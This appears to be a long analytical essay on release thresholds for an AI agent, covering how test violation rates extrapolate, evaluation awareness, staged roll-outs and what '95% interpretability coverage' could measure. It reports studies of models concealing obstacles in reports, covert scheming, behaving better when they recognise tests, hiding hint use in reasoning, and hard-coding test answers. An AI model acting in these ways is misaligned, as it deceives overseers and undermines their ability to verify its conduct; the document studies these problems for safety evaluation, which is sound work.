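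The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was in how often it used the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. They also point out that a simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million.

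An error of this size could put the agent over its limit. If the company forecast one violation in 10 million actions and the true rate were 21 times higher, that rate would be nearly eight times the limit of 2.7 in 10 million.

### New permissions and tasks

Suppose the company forbids emailing customer data to outsiders, but the agent has no email tool during the trial. If p is the probability that the agent would break this rule in any given email, the probability of no violations in zero emails is (1 − p)⁰, which equals 1 for every value of p. A clean record is therefore equally likely for an agent that would leak data in every email and one that never would.

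If the agent gets the email tool on release and 1% of its actions are emails, it will send 100,000 a day. Nothing in the trial rules out a violation in every one of them, so the upper bound rises from 100 violations a day to more than 100,000. To bound the leak rate at one in 10,000 emails, the company needs about 30,000 leak-free emails from a setting where the agent could have leaked something.

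A permission system that blocks forbidden emails still allows the company to gather some evidence about the agent's behaviour, if the agent has the email tool and the company logs each attempt. An agent that never tries to send a forbidden email may well be respecting the rule, but it may also have learned from an earlier refusal that the attempt would fail. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that blocking actions limits what the company can learn about how models would act without the safeguards.

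Permissions can also be dangerous only in combination. An agent can leak a customer record by email only if it can both read records and send email. The company could run a long trial of each permission separately, without incident, and still have no evidence about how an agent with both would behave.

A model's clean record in a sandbox partly reflects the sandbox's restrictions, which the next stage loosens. This weakens any inference from how a model behaves in OpenAI's research stage to how it will behave in later ones.

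Simulation can fill part of the gap, because it lets an agent attempt actions that would be too risky on live systems. Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate an agent's tool responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. Another model then tried to tell the real continuation from the simulated one. It picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, about the rate expected from guessing.

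The company could use such a simulator to let the agent send emails that are never delivered. But past sessions contain few examples of work that requires the new permission. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the forecasts would stay accurate if a model's abilities changed suddenly.

### A new version

Restarting the record after every update is the safest policy, but it requires a lot of new testing and is sometimes unnecessary. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) study the roll-out of self-driving vehicles in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. They say that to keep the old record, the developer must convincingly show that the change does not reduce safety. The developer can then count the old version's safe operation as if it were the new version's, and any error will be on the cautious side.

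Doubt about an update weakens the old version's record as evidence about the new one. If the company is 95% sure that the old version meets the limit and 90% sure that the update made nothing worse, it can claim only 85% confidence that the new version meets the limit, because either belief could be wrong. Testing the old version for longer could raise that figure to 90% at most.

The GPT-5 releases give some idea of how well one version's behaviour predicts the next's. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 with a simple guess that every kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been in the preceding model. Overall, the simulation did no better than the guess, but it was closer for eight of the 11 rates, out of 20, that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The preceding model's record was a reasonable starting estimate, but it couldn't be used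 to identify which rates would change. Earlier records were also no help in predicting new behaviour. The calculator habit, for example, first appeared in GPT-5.1, so it was absent from the original GPT-5's record.

For the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more while a single version was in use than between successive versions, although the largest changes came with new versions. OpenAI was also editing the models' standing instructions during those periods, which may explain part of the variation.

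A stable overall score can hide changes in particular behaviours. According to OpenAI's system card (the safety document that accompanies a model), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. But they were more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on their work, and OpenAI had to adjust them after finding that they were less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals).

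A company should therefore decide constraint by constraint whether an old record still counts. The case for counting it is strongest when a change only narrows what the agent can do, such as a new filter on commands, though the company would still need to check what the agent tries after the filter stops it. The case is weakest after retraining, which can affect any behaviour. OpenAI says that evidence that established confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

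### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If this recognition changes the model's behaviour, its test results may not predict how it behaves in ordinary use, even when the scale, permissions and version stay the same.

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, reported a sharp rise between an early 2025 model and experimental ones trained by reinforcement learning. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* gives a figure from Anthropic's system card for that model. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI, who compared six models'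 behaviour in one safety test with their behaviour in similar situations in real coding work. Williams and colleagues also gave finished transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test.

| Source | Model | Measure | In tests | In real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Signs of awareness | 1 to 2% | — |
| Hobbhahn | Experimental models | Signs of awareness | 20.6% | — |
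| Transformer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Called out the test or refused to answer | About 13% | — |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Awareness in written reasoning (scheming tests) | 26.8% | 0.018% |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Transcripts classified as tests | 98.9 to 100% | 5.4% |
| Infobae | Six OpenAI models | Awareness in written reasoning | 57.0 to 83.7% | 4.6 to 23.5% |

The rows use different tests and measures, so they don't form a single trend. In the two GPT-5.2 rows, the model seldom mentioned a test in its reasoning, yet a copy of it could identify nearly every test transcript when asked. Counting mentions may therefore miss most of a model's awareness of being tested. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models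 grow more capable*.

A model's awareness of being tested matters for a threshold only if it changes behaviour, and several experiments suggest that it does. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the company and Apollo Research trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. OpenAI cautions that greater awareness of being tested may have affected these results. Hobbhahn reports that covert behaviour increased when researchers removed evaluation awareness and decreased when they added it. With a threshold of 1%, o3 would have passed after training, but it would be unclear how much of the improvement would last outside the tests.

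Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested by suppressing internal patterns of activity associated with ideas such as "fake or suspicious content". Transformer reports that the model then mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles. Whatever the cause, the trial would underestimate the violation rate.

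Hsu and Arnesen found a gap in the other direction. All six models they tested respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input. Infobae notes that the test cases only approximately matched the real ones and that six models are a small sample. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, according to OpenAI, so the test was still useful for ranking models. A ranking is not enough for a threshold, which compares the measured value itself with a limit.

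For the agent, the company can calculate a cautious correction. Suppose the agent recognises the trial during a share a of its actions and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Only the remaining actions then provide evidence about its behaviour after release:

upper bound ≈ 3/((1 − a)n)

If the agent recognises 83.7% of trials, the highest figure in the OpenAI study, the upper bound on the violation rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 16,000, which would allow roughly 600 violations a day after release. If it recognises 99%, the bound is 1 in 1,000, and if it recognises every trial, there is no bound.

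This problem should be much smaller in a trial on customers' real work than in an artificial test. With the highest real-use figure, 23.5%, the bound rises only to about 1 in 77,000. Simulations based on real conversations can be nearly as good. Williams and colleagues' detector labelled 5.1% of their simulated conversations as tests, about the same as for real ones. But OpenAI warns that inconsistent responses from simulated tools can reveal that an environment is artificial, and that models are getting better at noticing these inconsistencies.

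### Advancing in small steps

A company cannot remove all these uncertainties before release, but it can limit how much depends on them at any one time by expanding the agent's use a little, waiting for the results, and using them to decide on the next expansion. Bishop and colleagues work out how large each expansion may be.

Like Zhao and colleagues, they use conservative Bayesian inference, but they ask how likely the system is to get through a stated amount of future operation without a mishap. The assessor's only starting belief is a probability P that the system has no dangerous faults. Let k be the future operation as a multiple of past operation, and x the probability that a faulty system would have survived the past operation without a mishap. The confidence in the next period is the lowest value, over all x between 0 and 1, of:

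[P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P)x]

When P is 92% and k is 5, the lowest value is about 95%, at x of about 0.69. An assessor who is 92% sure at the start can therefore be about 95% sure that the system will operate safely for five times as long as it already has.

For the agent, it makes sense to treat a severe incident as the mishap, because the tolerable rate already allows 2.7 violations a day. Nobody could claim that the agent is incapable of causing one. Bishop and colleagues, however, allow an assessor to replace "no faults" with a failure rate so low that it adds almost nothing to the risk in the period under study. An agent that meets the limit of one severe incident in ten years has less than a 1% chance of one in a month at full pace, so the replacement is reasonable here. If the company is 92% sure that the agent meets the limit, it could proceed like this for as long as no severe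 incident occurs:

| Month | Actions a day | Actions in the month | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trial) | 10,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 50,000 | 1.5 million | 1.8 million |
| 3 | 300,000 | 9 million | 10.8 million |
| 4 | 1.8 million | 54 million | 64.8 million |
| 5 | 10 million | 300 million | 364.8 million |

The agent reaches full pace in the fifth month instead of the second. If it has a serious fault, the company may discover it while the agent is doing far less work. The steps must also be long enough for customers to notice harm. If they typically take three weeks to notice lost data, the company cannot yet count the last three weeks of each month as free of incidents.

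Most of the confidence in this schedule comes from the initial 92%, since the evidence raises it only to 95%. A 5% chance of a severe incident in one month is also about six times the tolerable average. A company that wanted 99% confidence at each step would have to start from 98%. One that started from 50% and wanted 95% could extend its record by only a fifth at each step, and would need 29 steps before it could approve a single day at full pace. The starting confidence has to come from elsewhere, such as reliable backups that make permanent data loss unlikely.

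A steadily growing fleet needs a different calculation because it operates more each month. If vehicles enter service at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, and the safe period ahead is √(k + 1) − 1 times the period already completed. For k = 5 this is 1.45, so a year without a mishap supports about another 17 months.

A sudden expansion of the fleet shortens the period of future operation that its safe record can support. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles operate safely for 24 months, which is enough to support another 120 months if the fleet stays the same size. If production then starts at ten vehicles a month, the supported period drops to ten months. If production instead starts at three a month and rises to ten a month after a year, the supported period never falls below 15.4 months during the expansion.

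All these figures assume that the system and its use stay the same. A summer of safe driving is weak evidence of safety in winter, and an agent's record with small firms may not apply to hospitals. The method also cannot continue after a mishap, because even one disproves its assumption that the system is free of dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop after an accident early in a roll-out, but not later, when even an acceptably safe fleet will eventually have one.

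The schedule therefore works only if the company changes one thing at a time. While it increases the number of actions, it should keep the agent's permissions and model fixed. When it adds a permission, it should start it at a small scale with its own record. Commercial release cycles make this difficult. The four GPT-5 versions that Williams and colleagues studied were in use over about eight months, or roughly two months each. At that pace, the agent would get a new model before the fourth month of its schedule, and the company would have to delay the update, start again, or show that the old record still applies.

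## What could "95% interpretability coverage" measure?

The company's second threshold is 95% interpretability coverage, but "interpretability coverage" is not a standard quantity. The term could reasonably refer to at least six measurements, which count such different things that the same agent could score 99% on one and 20% on another.

Two recent papers use similar terms. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) formally defines "interpretability coverage", but only for classifiers that are partly made of simple rules. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) proposes "Verification Coverage", which records whether a deployment has six protections, such as monitoring and a named responsible person, not how much of the model anyone understands.

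### Decisions covered by a rule

The classifiers that Jabbar Zare and colleagues study are hybrid models. A hybrid model decides some cases with rules and sends the rest to a black box, a model too complicated for people to follow. One example predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Its first rule predicts that a defendant aged 30 or over with no previous crimes will not. Defendants who match none of its three rules go to a random forest, which combines many decision trees. For any group of cases:

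interpretability coverage = cases decided by a rule / all cases in the group

The rules are the model's actual procedure for the cases they cover, but coverage can differ greatly between demographic groups. Jabbar Zare and colleagues trained about 10,000 models with each of four methods, using data on defendants, incomes and employment. In several settings the gap in coverage came close to 100 percentage points, so rules decided nearly every case in one group and hardly any in another. The gaps were largest when rules decided between a quarter and three-quarters of all cases. Equally accurate models also differed in which individuals' cases they decided by rule. When the researchers limited the gap to five points during training, the gap also shrank substantially on new data, with little loss of accuracy.

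Coverage can be 95% overall even if one type of action isn't covered at all. If deletions make up 5% of the agent's actions, the rules could cover every other action and no deletions.

A language model makes all the decisions of the agent in the running example, so the agent is not a hybrid model. The company would have to fit rules to the agent's behaviour afterwards, and such rules can predict a decision without causing it. The company would also need two numbers, the share of actions the rules cover and the share of those they predict correctly. If the rules cover 95% of actions and are right about 98% of those, they correctly predict only about 93% of all actions.

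A high figure on both counts may still be trivial. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 99% of the agent's actions only read files. The rule "the agent will read a file" covers every action and is right 99% of the time, but it doesn't explain when the agent does something else.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Four of the other definitions depend on a sparse autoencoder or a closely related tool. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A single number usually doesn't stand for one concept, because the neurons that produce these numbers usually respond to many unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) suggests one reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so not every concept can have its own neuron.

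A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites this activity as a combination of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out the basic version:

1. An encoder turns the activity x into a longer list of feature strengths, h = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ). ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so features are either off or on to some degree.
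2. A decoder tries to rebuild the original activity from the features, x̂ = W_d h + b_d. Each feature adds its own fixed pattern of activity, in proportion to its strength.
3. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The first term is the squared error in the rebuilt activity. The second adds up the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero.

The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. A lower λ lets the autoencoder rebuild the activity more accurately, but with more features per token. Researchers mostly study autoencoders with 20 to 200 active features per token, out of a dictionary that may contain tens of thousands. They read passages in which a feature is active and try to work out what it represents.

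Researchers judge autoencoders by indirect measures because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check the results against. OpenAI's researchers used four such measures when they trained autoencoders on GPT-4 in 2024. Karvonen and colleagues applied eight to more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. They argue that no single score can meaningfully combine the eight, because the weights would be arbitrary and would hide the trade-offs. A company that wants one coverage figure from an autoencoder therefore has to choose which of the autoencoder's properties to count.

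### Variance explained

One candidate is the share of the variation in a model's activity that the features reproduce. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) describes it as the fraction of variance in the original activity that the reconstruction preserves. If x̄ is the average activity, then over a test set:

variance explained = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Suppose the activations' squared distances from their average add up to 1,000 and the autoencoder's squared errors add up to 50. The autoencoder then explains 95% of the variance. This percentage describes squared activity at one place in the model and doesn't directly measure how much of the model's decisions the autoencoder explains.

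Measured values vary widely with the tool. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) compares sparse autoencoders with skip transcoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Both tools use sparse features, but a transcoder predicts a component's output from its input, while an autoencoder reconstructs the activity it is given. At the four layers tested, the autoencoders explained 16.5% to 21.6% of the variance, and the transcoders explained 67.1% to 81.7%.

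When the researchers ran the model on the autoencoders' version of its activity, its prediction error rose by only 1.1% to 2.1%, so the autoencoders' low scores did not mean that they had lost most of the information the model uses. The error also did not always rise less at layers where the autoencoder explained more of the variance. It rose by 1.1% at layer 10, with 16.5% of the variance explained, and by 2.1% at layer 18, with 20.9%. Large differences in activity count more toward variance, whether or not they affect what the model does next.

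### Loss recovered

A second measure deals with this by looking at the model's performance. Researchers replace the activity at one layer with the autoencoder's version, let the model carry on from there, and see how much worse it predicts the next token. The measure of that error, the loss, is the same quantity as log-perplexity. They need a baseline too, which is the loss when the model gets no useful activity from that layer at all. Then:

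loss recovered = (baseline loss − replacement loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

A score of 100% means that the replacement is as good as the original for predicting text, and 0% means that it is no better than the baseline. Suppose the model's original loss is 2.0 and the replacement raises it to 2.4:

| Baseline loss | Calculation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (10 − 2.4) / (10 − 2.0) = 7.6 / 8.0 | 95% |
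| 4 | (4 − 2.4) / (4 − 2.0) = 1.6 / 2.0 | 80% |

The explanation is equally good in both rows, but only the first meets a 95% threshold, because a worse baseline gives the autoencoder a higher score. Karvonen and colleagues set the activity to zero for their baseline. This can leave the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and its predictions may then be little better than random. A loss of 10 is equivalent to guessing among about 22,000 equally likely tokens. A company could instead replace the activity with its average over many texts, which usually does less damage. A loss of 4 is equivalent to guessing among about 55 tokens.

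A loss of 2.4 instead of 2.0 is also a bigger change than "95% recovered" suggests. It lowers the typical probability the model gives the correct token from 13.5% to 9.1%, or by about a third. On OpenAI's own code, the difference in log-perplexity between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was only about 0.08. The comparison is loose because the test texts differ, but it suggests that the missing 5% could include much of what makes one generation of models more capable than the last.

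Loss recovered and variance explained can also give different scores for the same autoencoder. If Gemma-2-2B had an original loss of 2.0 and a baseline loss of 10, a 1.1% rise in loss would give a loss recovered of 99.7%. The autoencoder at layer 10 would then pass the 95% threshold on loss recovered but score 16.5% on variance explained.

An explanation can also score 100% on either measure without anyone understanding it. Karvonen and colleagues include principal component analysis, an ordinary statistical technique, among their comparisons. It rewrites the activity in terms of new directions and, if it keeps all of them, reproduces the activity perfectly. But nearly every direction is then active on every token, and people understand the activity no better than before. An infinitely large dictionary could also reproduce everything with one active feature at a time and still give no useful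 insight. A reconstruction score therefore means little without the size of the dictionary and the number of features active on each token.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests the link between reconstruction and understanding on artificial data, where the researchers know the true features because they made them. The design that explained the most variance recovered the true features poorly, while Matryoshka, the design that recovered them best, explained comparatively little variance. Karvonen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real language models.

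Most of these scores also apply to only one layer. If a company replaced the activity at every layer, small errors in the first layer could grow at each later one. A loss recovered score of 95% at layer 12 therefore does not show that the features account for 95% of the whole model's performance.

### Features with a tested description

A company could instead count the features that people can describe in words. In SAEBench's test, a language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of it, such as "names of rivers". A language model acting as judge then uses that description to predict which of 14 new passages will activate the feature. Two of the passages are among those that activate it most strongly, two come from those that activate it to varying degrees, and ten are random.

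Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran this test five times on an autoencoder with about 65,000 features, trained on Gemma-2-2B. The average accuracy was 83.9%. This is the share of correct predictions, not the share of features with a good description, so it isn't comparable to 95% coverage. The baseline is also high. If none of the random passages activates the feature, a judge who answers "no" to every passage is right about ten of the 14, or 71%. An accuracy of 83.9% is a little under halfway from that baseline to a perfect score.

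To turn accuracy into coverage, the company needs a pass mark:

description coverage = features whose description passes the test / features tested

Suppose 1,000 features are tested with 14 passages each. The judge gets at least 12 passages right for 600 features, and all 14 right for 250 of those. Coverage is 60% if the pass mark is 12 and 25% if it is 14, although the average accuracy could be about 84% in either case.

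A coverage percentage also depends on which features are counted. SAEBench samples only features that are active at least some of the time, so features that never switch on do not count against the autoencoder. That is reasonable for comparing designs, but the autoencoder's features are not the same as the model's. In the artificial data that Chanin used, the model has 16,384 true features and the autoencoder has room for 4,096. Even if every feature in the autoencoder had a perfect description, at most a quarter of the model's features would have one, though these could be the most common features and account for much more than a quarter of the activity. Nobody knows how many features a real language model has, so nobody can calculate what share of them has been described.

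A description can also be nearly right. Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault called absorption, in which a feature for a general concept stays off when a more specific feature is active in its place. A feature for "starts with S" may be active on 95% of the words that start with S and inexplicably stay off for the other 5%. The description would probably pass the test, because a sample of 14 passages would rarely include one of those words.

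Chanin also found that, on the autoencoder he tested, two single runs of the description test have to differ by at least 1.6 percentage points before the difference is likely to be real, so a company could not treat 94% as a failure and 95% as a pass after one run of each. He could not check this test against known features, because artificial features have no meaning to describe. Two other SAEBench measures, which assess how cleanly features separate different concepts, were less reliable. At some settings, they gave autoencoders lower scores the longer the autoencoders were trained.

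### Prompts that researchers can trace

Knowing what the features represent doesn't explain how the model gets from a question to an answer. An attribution graph is a diagram of that process for one prompt and one output token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how Anthropic builds one:

1. Researchers train a transcoder whose features can stand in for the model's neurons. Each feature reads the activity at one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and later ones. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, has 30 million features.
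2. They run a prompt through the model and record which features are active.
3. They add an error node wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activity. An error node stands for whatever is missing, and nobody can interpret it.
4. They calculate how strongly each active feature affects each later one, by multiplying its strength by the weight of the connection. These effects become the arrows of the graph.
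5. They remove the nodes and arrows that contribute least, then label the remaining features and group similar ones.
6. They change features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model goes through an intermediate step, although it also uses a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

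With invented numbers, the arithmetic at one node might look like this. A "Texas" feature has a strength of 2 and a connection of 1.5 to the feature for saying "Austin", so it contributes 3. A "say a capital" feature contributes 2, and an error node contributes 0.5. The total is 5.5, of which interpretable features supply 5, or 91%. A company could add up such shares over a whole graph and call the result coverage, or it could count the prompts for which the graph gives people a satisfactory explanation:

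tracing coverage = prompts with a satisfactory account / prompts tried

Coverage could measure the share of prompts for which researchers get satisfying insight into how the model works. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues put this at about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say it is hard to quantify precisely. Even in those cases, the explanation captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate also depends on what those researchers found satisfying, so another team could reach a different figure from the same attribution graphs. A threshold based on this measure would need written criteria and at least two people to apply them independently.

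The same method also yields figures higher than 25%, depending on what is measured, and a careless reader could mistake them for coverage. Ameisen and colleagues ran an 18-layer research model with features in place of its neurons and without error nodes. Its most likely next token matched the original model's for 50% of prompts. They had used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, and leaving out the easier ones probably lowered the score. With the error nodes put back, the match is exact for every prompt, because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss.

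Removing the weaker nodes typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes, but it also reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20%. The remaining graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. A more complete graph would be even harder to read and understand.

The graphs also leave out attention, the part of a model that moves information between tokens. The researchers take the original model's attention as given, so they can see which information moved but not why. In one example, the model completes the acronym of the invented "National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect this is because the word mainly affects attention.

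Choosing a unit is also difficult for the agent, because a graph explains a single token, while one action may be a command of 30 tokens. If each token independently had a 95% chance of a satisfactory explanation, only 21% of such commands would be satisfactorily explained in full. The company would also have to trace a sample, since nobody could study graphs for 300,000 actions. If it chose 100 actions at random and explained 95 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 89% to 98%.

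### Answers whose stated reasoning names the cause

The last definition uses models' own explanations. Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the agent on trial could do so before each action. If the company counted every action that came with an explanation, coverage would be 100%. It is more useful to ask whether the explanation is faithful to the real cause of the decision.

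To check this, researchers need cases in which they know the cause. They can ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches from C to B, the hint probably made the difference, and the researchers can see whether the written reasoning mentions it:

faithfulness rate = answers changed by the hint whose reasoning mentions it / answers changed by the hint

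A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which Konrad and colleagues cite, found that reasoning models often did not reveal that they had used hints they were given. GPT-5.2 also mentioned being tested less often than a copy of it could recognise a test. Both findings are reasons not to infer much from a model's silence.

The denominator can make a large difference. Suppose researchers add hints to 1,000 questions, the hints change 100 answers, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of those. The faithfulness rate among the changed answers is 50%. If the company assumes that the reasoning behind the other 900 answers was faithful, it can report 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. Nobody has tested that assumption, because the causes of those 900 answers are unknown.

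Some answers would also have changed without the hint, since a model can give different answers to the same question. Researchers can estimate how many by asking the original question repeatedly. The remaining limit, which is harder to remove, is that the rate only covers causes researchers know how to plant. A model may disclose that an expert's opinion influenced its answer but not disclose other influences, such as a wish to avoid being shut down.

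### One agent, six scores

Suppose the company measures its agent in all six ways and gets results like those in the examples above. The last column shows what the company could report if it changed one measurement choice but not the agent.

| Definition | What the percentage is a share of | Stricter measurement | Looser measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered by a rule | Actions | 0% (only rules that the agent actually follows) | 99% (any rule that predicts the action) |
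| Variance explained | Variation in activity at one layer | 20% (sparse autoencoder) | 100% (all principal components) |
| Loss recovered | Gap between baseline and original loss | 80% (baseline loss of 4) | 95% (baseline loss of 10) |
| Features with a tested description | Features sampled from the dictionary | 25% (14 of 14 predictions right) | 60% (at least 12 of 14 right) |
| Prompts traced | Prompts tried | 25% (satisfactory account) | 100% (output matched, with error nodes) |
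| Reasoning that names the cause | Answers | 50% (answers changed by a hint) | 95% (all answers, assuming the rest are faithful) |

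## Is 95% coverage enough to justify advancing?

A score of 95% on any of these measures would not by itself justify the wider release. The case for the threshold rests on three assumptions:

1. When a method explains a decision, people can check whether the agent had an acceptable reason for it.
2. These checks reveal the dangerous decisions.
3. The unexplained 5% of decisions are too few to matter, or no more dangerous than the rest.

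A decision can be dangerous without breaking a constraint. For example, the agent might leave a customer's records alone only because it believes someone is watching. The log would show no violation, but the agent may act differently once it stops believing this. A correct explanation of the decision could reveal the problem.

### Are the explanations correct?

Coverage can count wrong explanations along with right ones. If a method explains 95% of decisions and 80% of its explanations are correct, it correctly explains only 76% of decisions. A wrong explanation may be worse than none, because a reviewer who accepts it will stop looking for the right one.

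A method that explains 95% of steps can fully explain a much smaller share of long tasks. If each step has a 95% chance of being explained and the gaps are independent, the method fully explains about 60% of ten-step tasks and 8% of tasks with 50 actions, like the agent's. If the gaps aren't independent, the figure for ten-step tasks could be anywhere from 50%, when every gap falls in a different task, to 95%, when the gaps fill whole tasks. The company should measure coverage by whole tasks wherever the danger lies in a sequence of actions, such as reading a customer's record and then emailing it.

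To use the 76% figure, the company has to know that 80% of its explanations are correct, and the usual scores can't establish that. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested those scores in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the learned weights with random numbers, and trained sparse autoencoders on both versions. They then had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the descriptions. In many settings, descriptions for the random models, which had learned nothing, scored about as well as those for the trained models. Variance explained was often similar too.

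The test can detect some kinds of nonsense. When the researchers fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of every token, the descriptions did little better than chance. But a random network still passes on much of the structure of the text it receives, and many of its features are easy to describe because they respond to only one or a few tokens. The trained models' features grew more abstract in later layers, but the scores did not reflect this. Heap and colleagues call the scores "useful but insufficient proxies" and recommend routine comparisons with random models, though they do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. If the company's method scores 95% on the agent and 90% on a randomised copy, most of the 95% does not depend on what the agent learned.

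Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model but randomised part of the autoencoder. They fixed some of its components at random values, or kept them close to random values, and trained the rest as usual:

| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
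| Detecting known concepts with single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are a little less damning than they look, because in the version that stayed close to random values, each feature's direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees during training, which leaves some room to learn. But a company could still reach nearly the same score with an autoencoder that had learned much less about the company's model.

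Researchers can test an explanation more directly by changing the model's activity, but the result depends on how they change it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examines the best-studied circuit in a language model. A circuit is a set of components that supposedly carries out one task. This one, in GPT-2, completes the sentence "John and Mary went to the store, and John bought flowers for" with "Mary". In the original study, replacing the activity outside the circuit with average values preserved 87% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John".

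Miller and colleagues tried other reasonable choices, such as cutting connections instead of whole components, or substituting activity from another sentence instead of an average. Some scores rose above 100%, meaning the circuit gave "Mary" a bigger lead over "John" than the whole model did, and others fell below zero, meaning the circuit put "John" ahead. The score also depended on whether they averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the whole model puts "Mary" ahead by 4 points in one sentence and 1 in another, while the circuit puts "Mary" ahead by 3 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 100%, but averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%.

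Scores also varied widely from sentence to sentence, so the circuit matched the model on average but not in many individual cases. That is a serious fault in a safety threshold, because a reviewer has to judge individual decisions. Korznikov and colleagues cite several later studies, from 2025, that found related problems in sparse autoencoders. The features changed with the autoencoder's settings or random starting values, or were disappointing in practical use.

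### Do the checks reveal danger?

A correct explanation helps only if the reader understands what it means. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then tried to identify the behaviour using various tools.

One of the behaviours was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code. A sparse autoencoder provided a relevant clue by finding active features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. In other cases, a tool misled it. When the researchers added a pattern of activity meant to make the models more honest, the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and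 the investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

Human reviewers might interpret the clues better, but checking 9,500 explained decisions a day at one minute each would take about 20 full-time reviewers during the trial. After the wider release, the company would need about 20,000, so it would have to check a small sample or rely on automated monitors.

### Is the unexplained 5% like the rest?

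If a system takes 10 million actions a day, 95% coverage leaves 500,000 of them unexplained, which is enough to matter. The threshold is therefore justified only if the unexplained actions are no more dangerous than the others.

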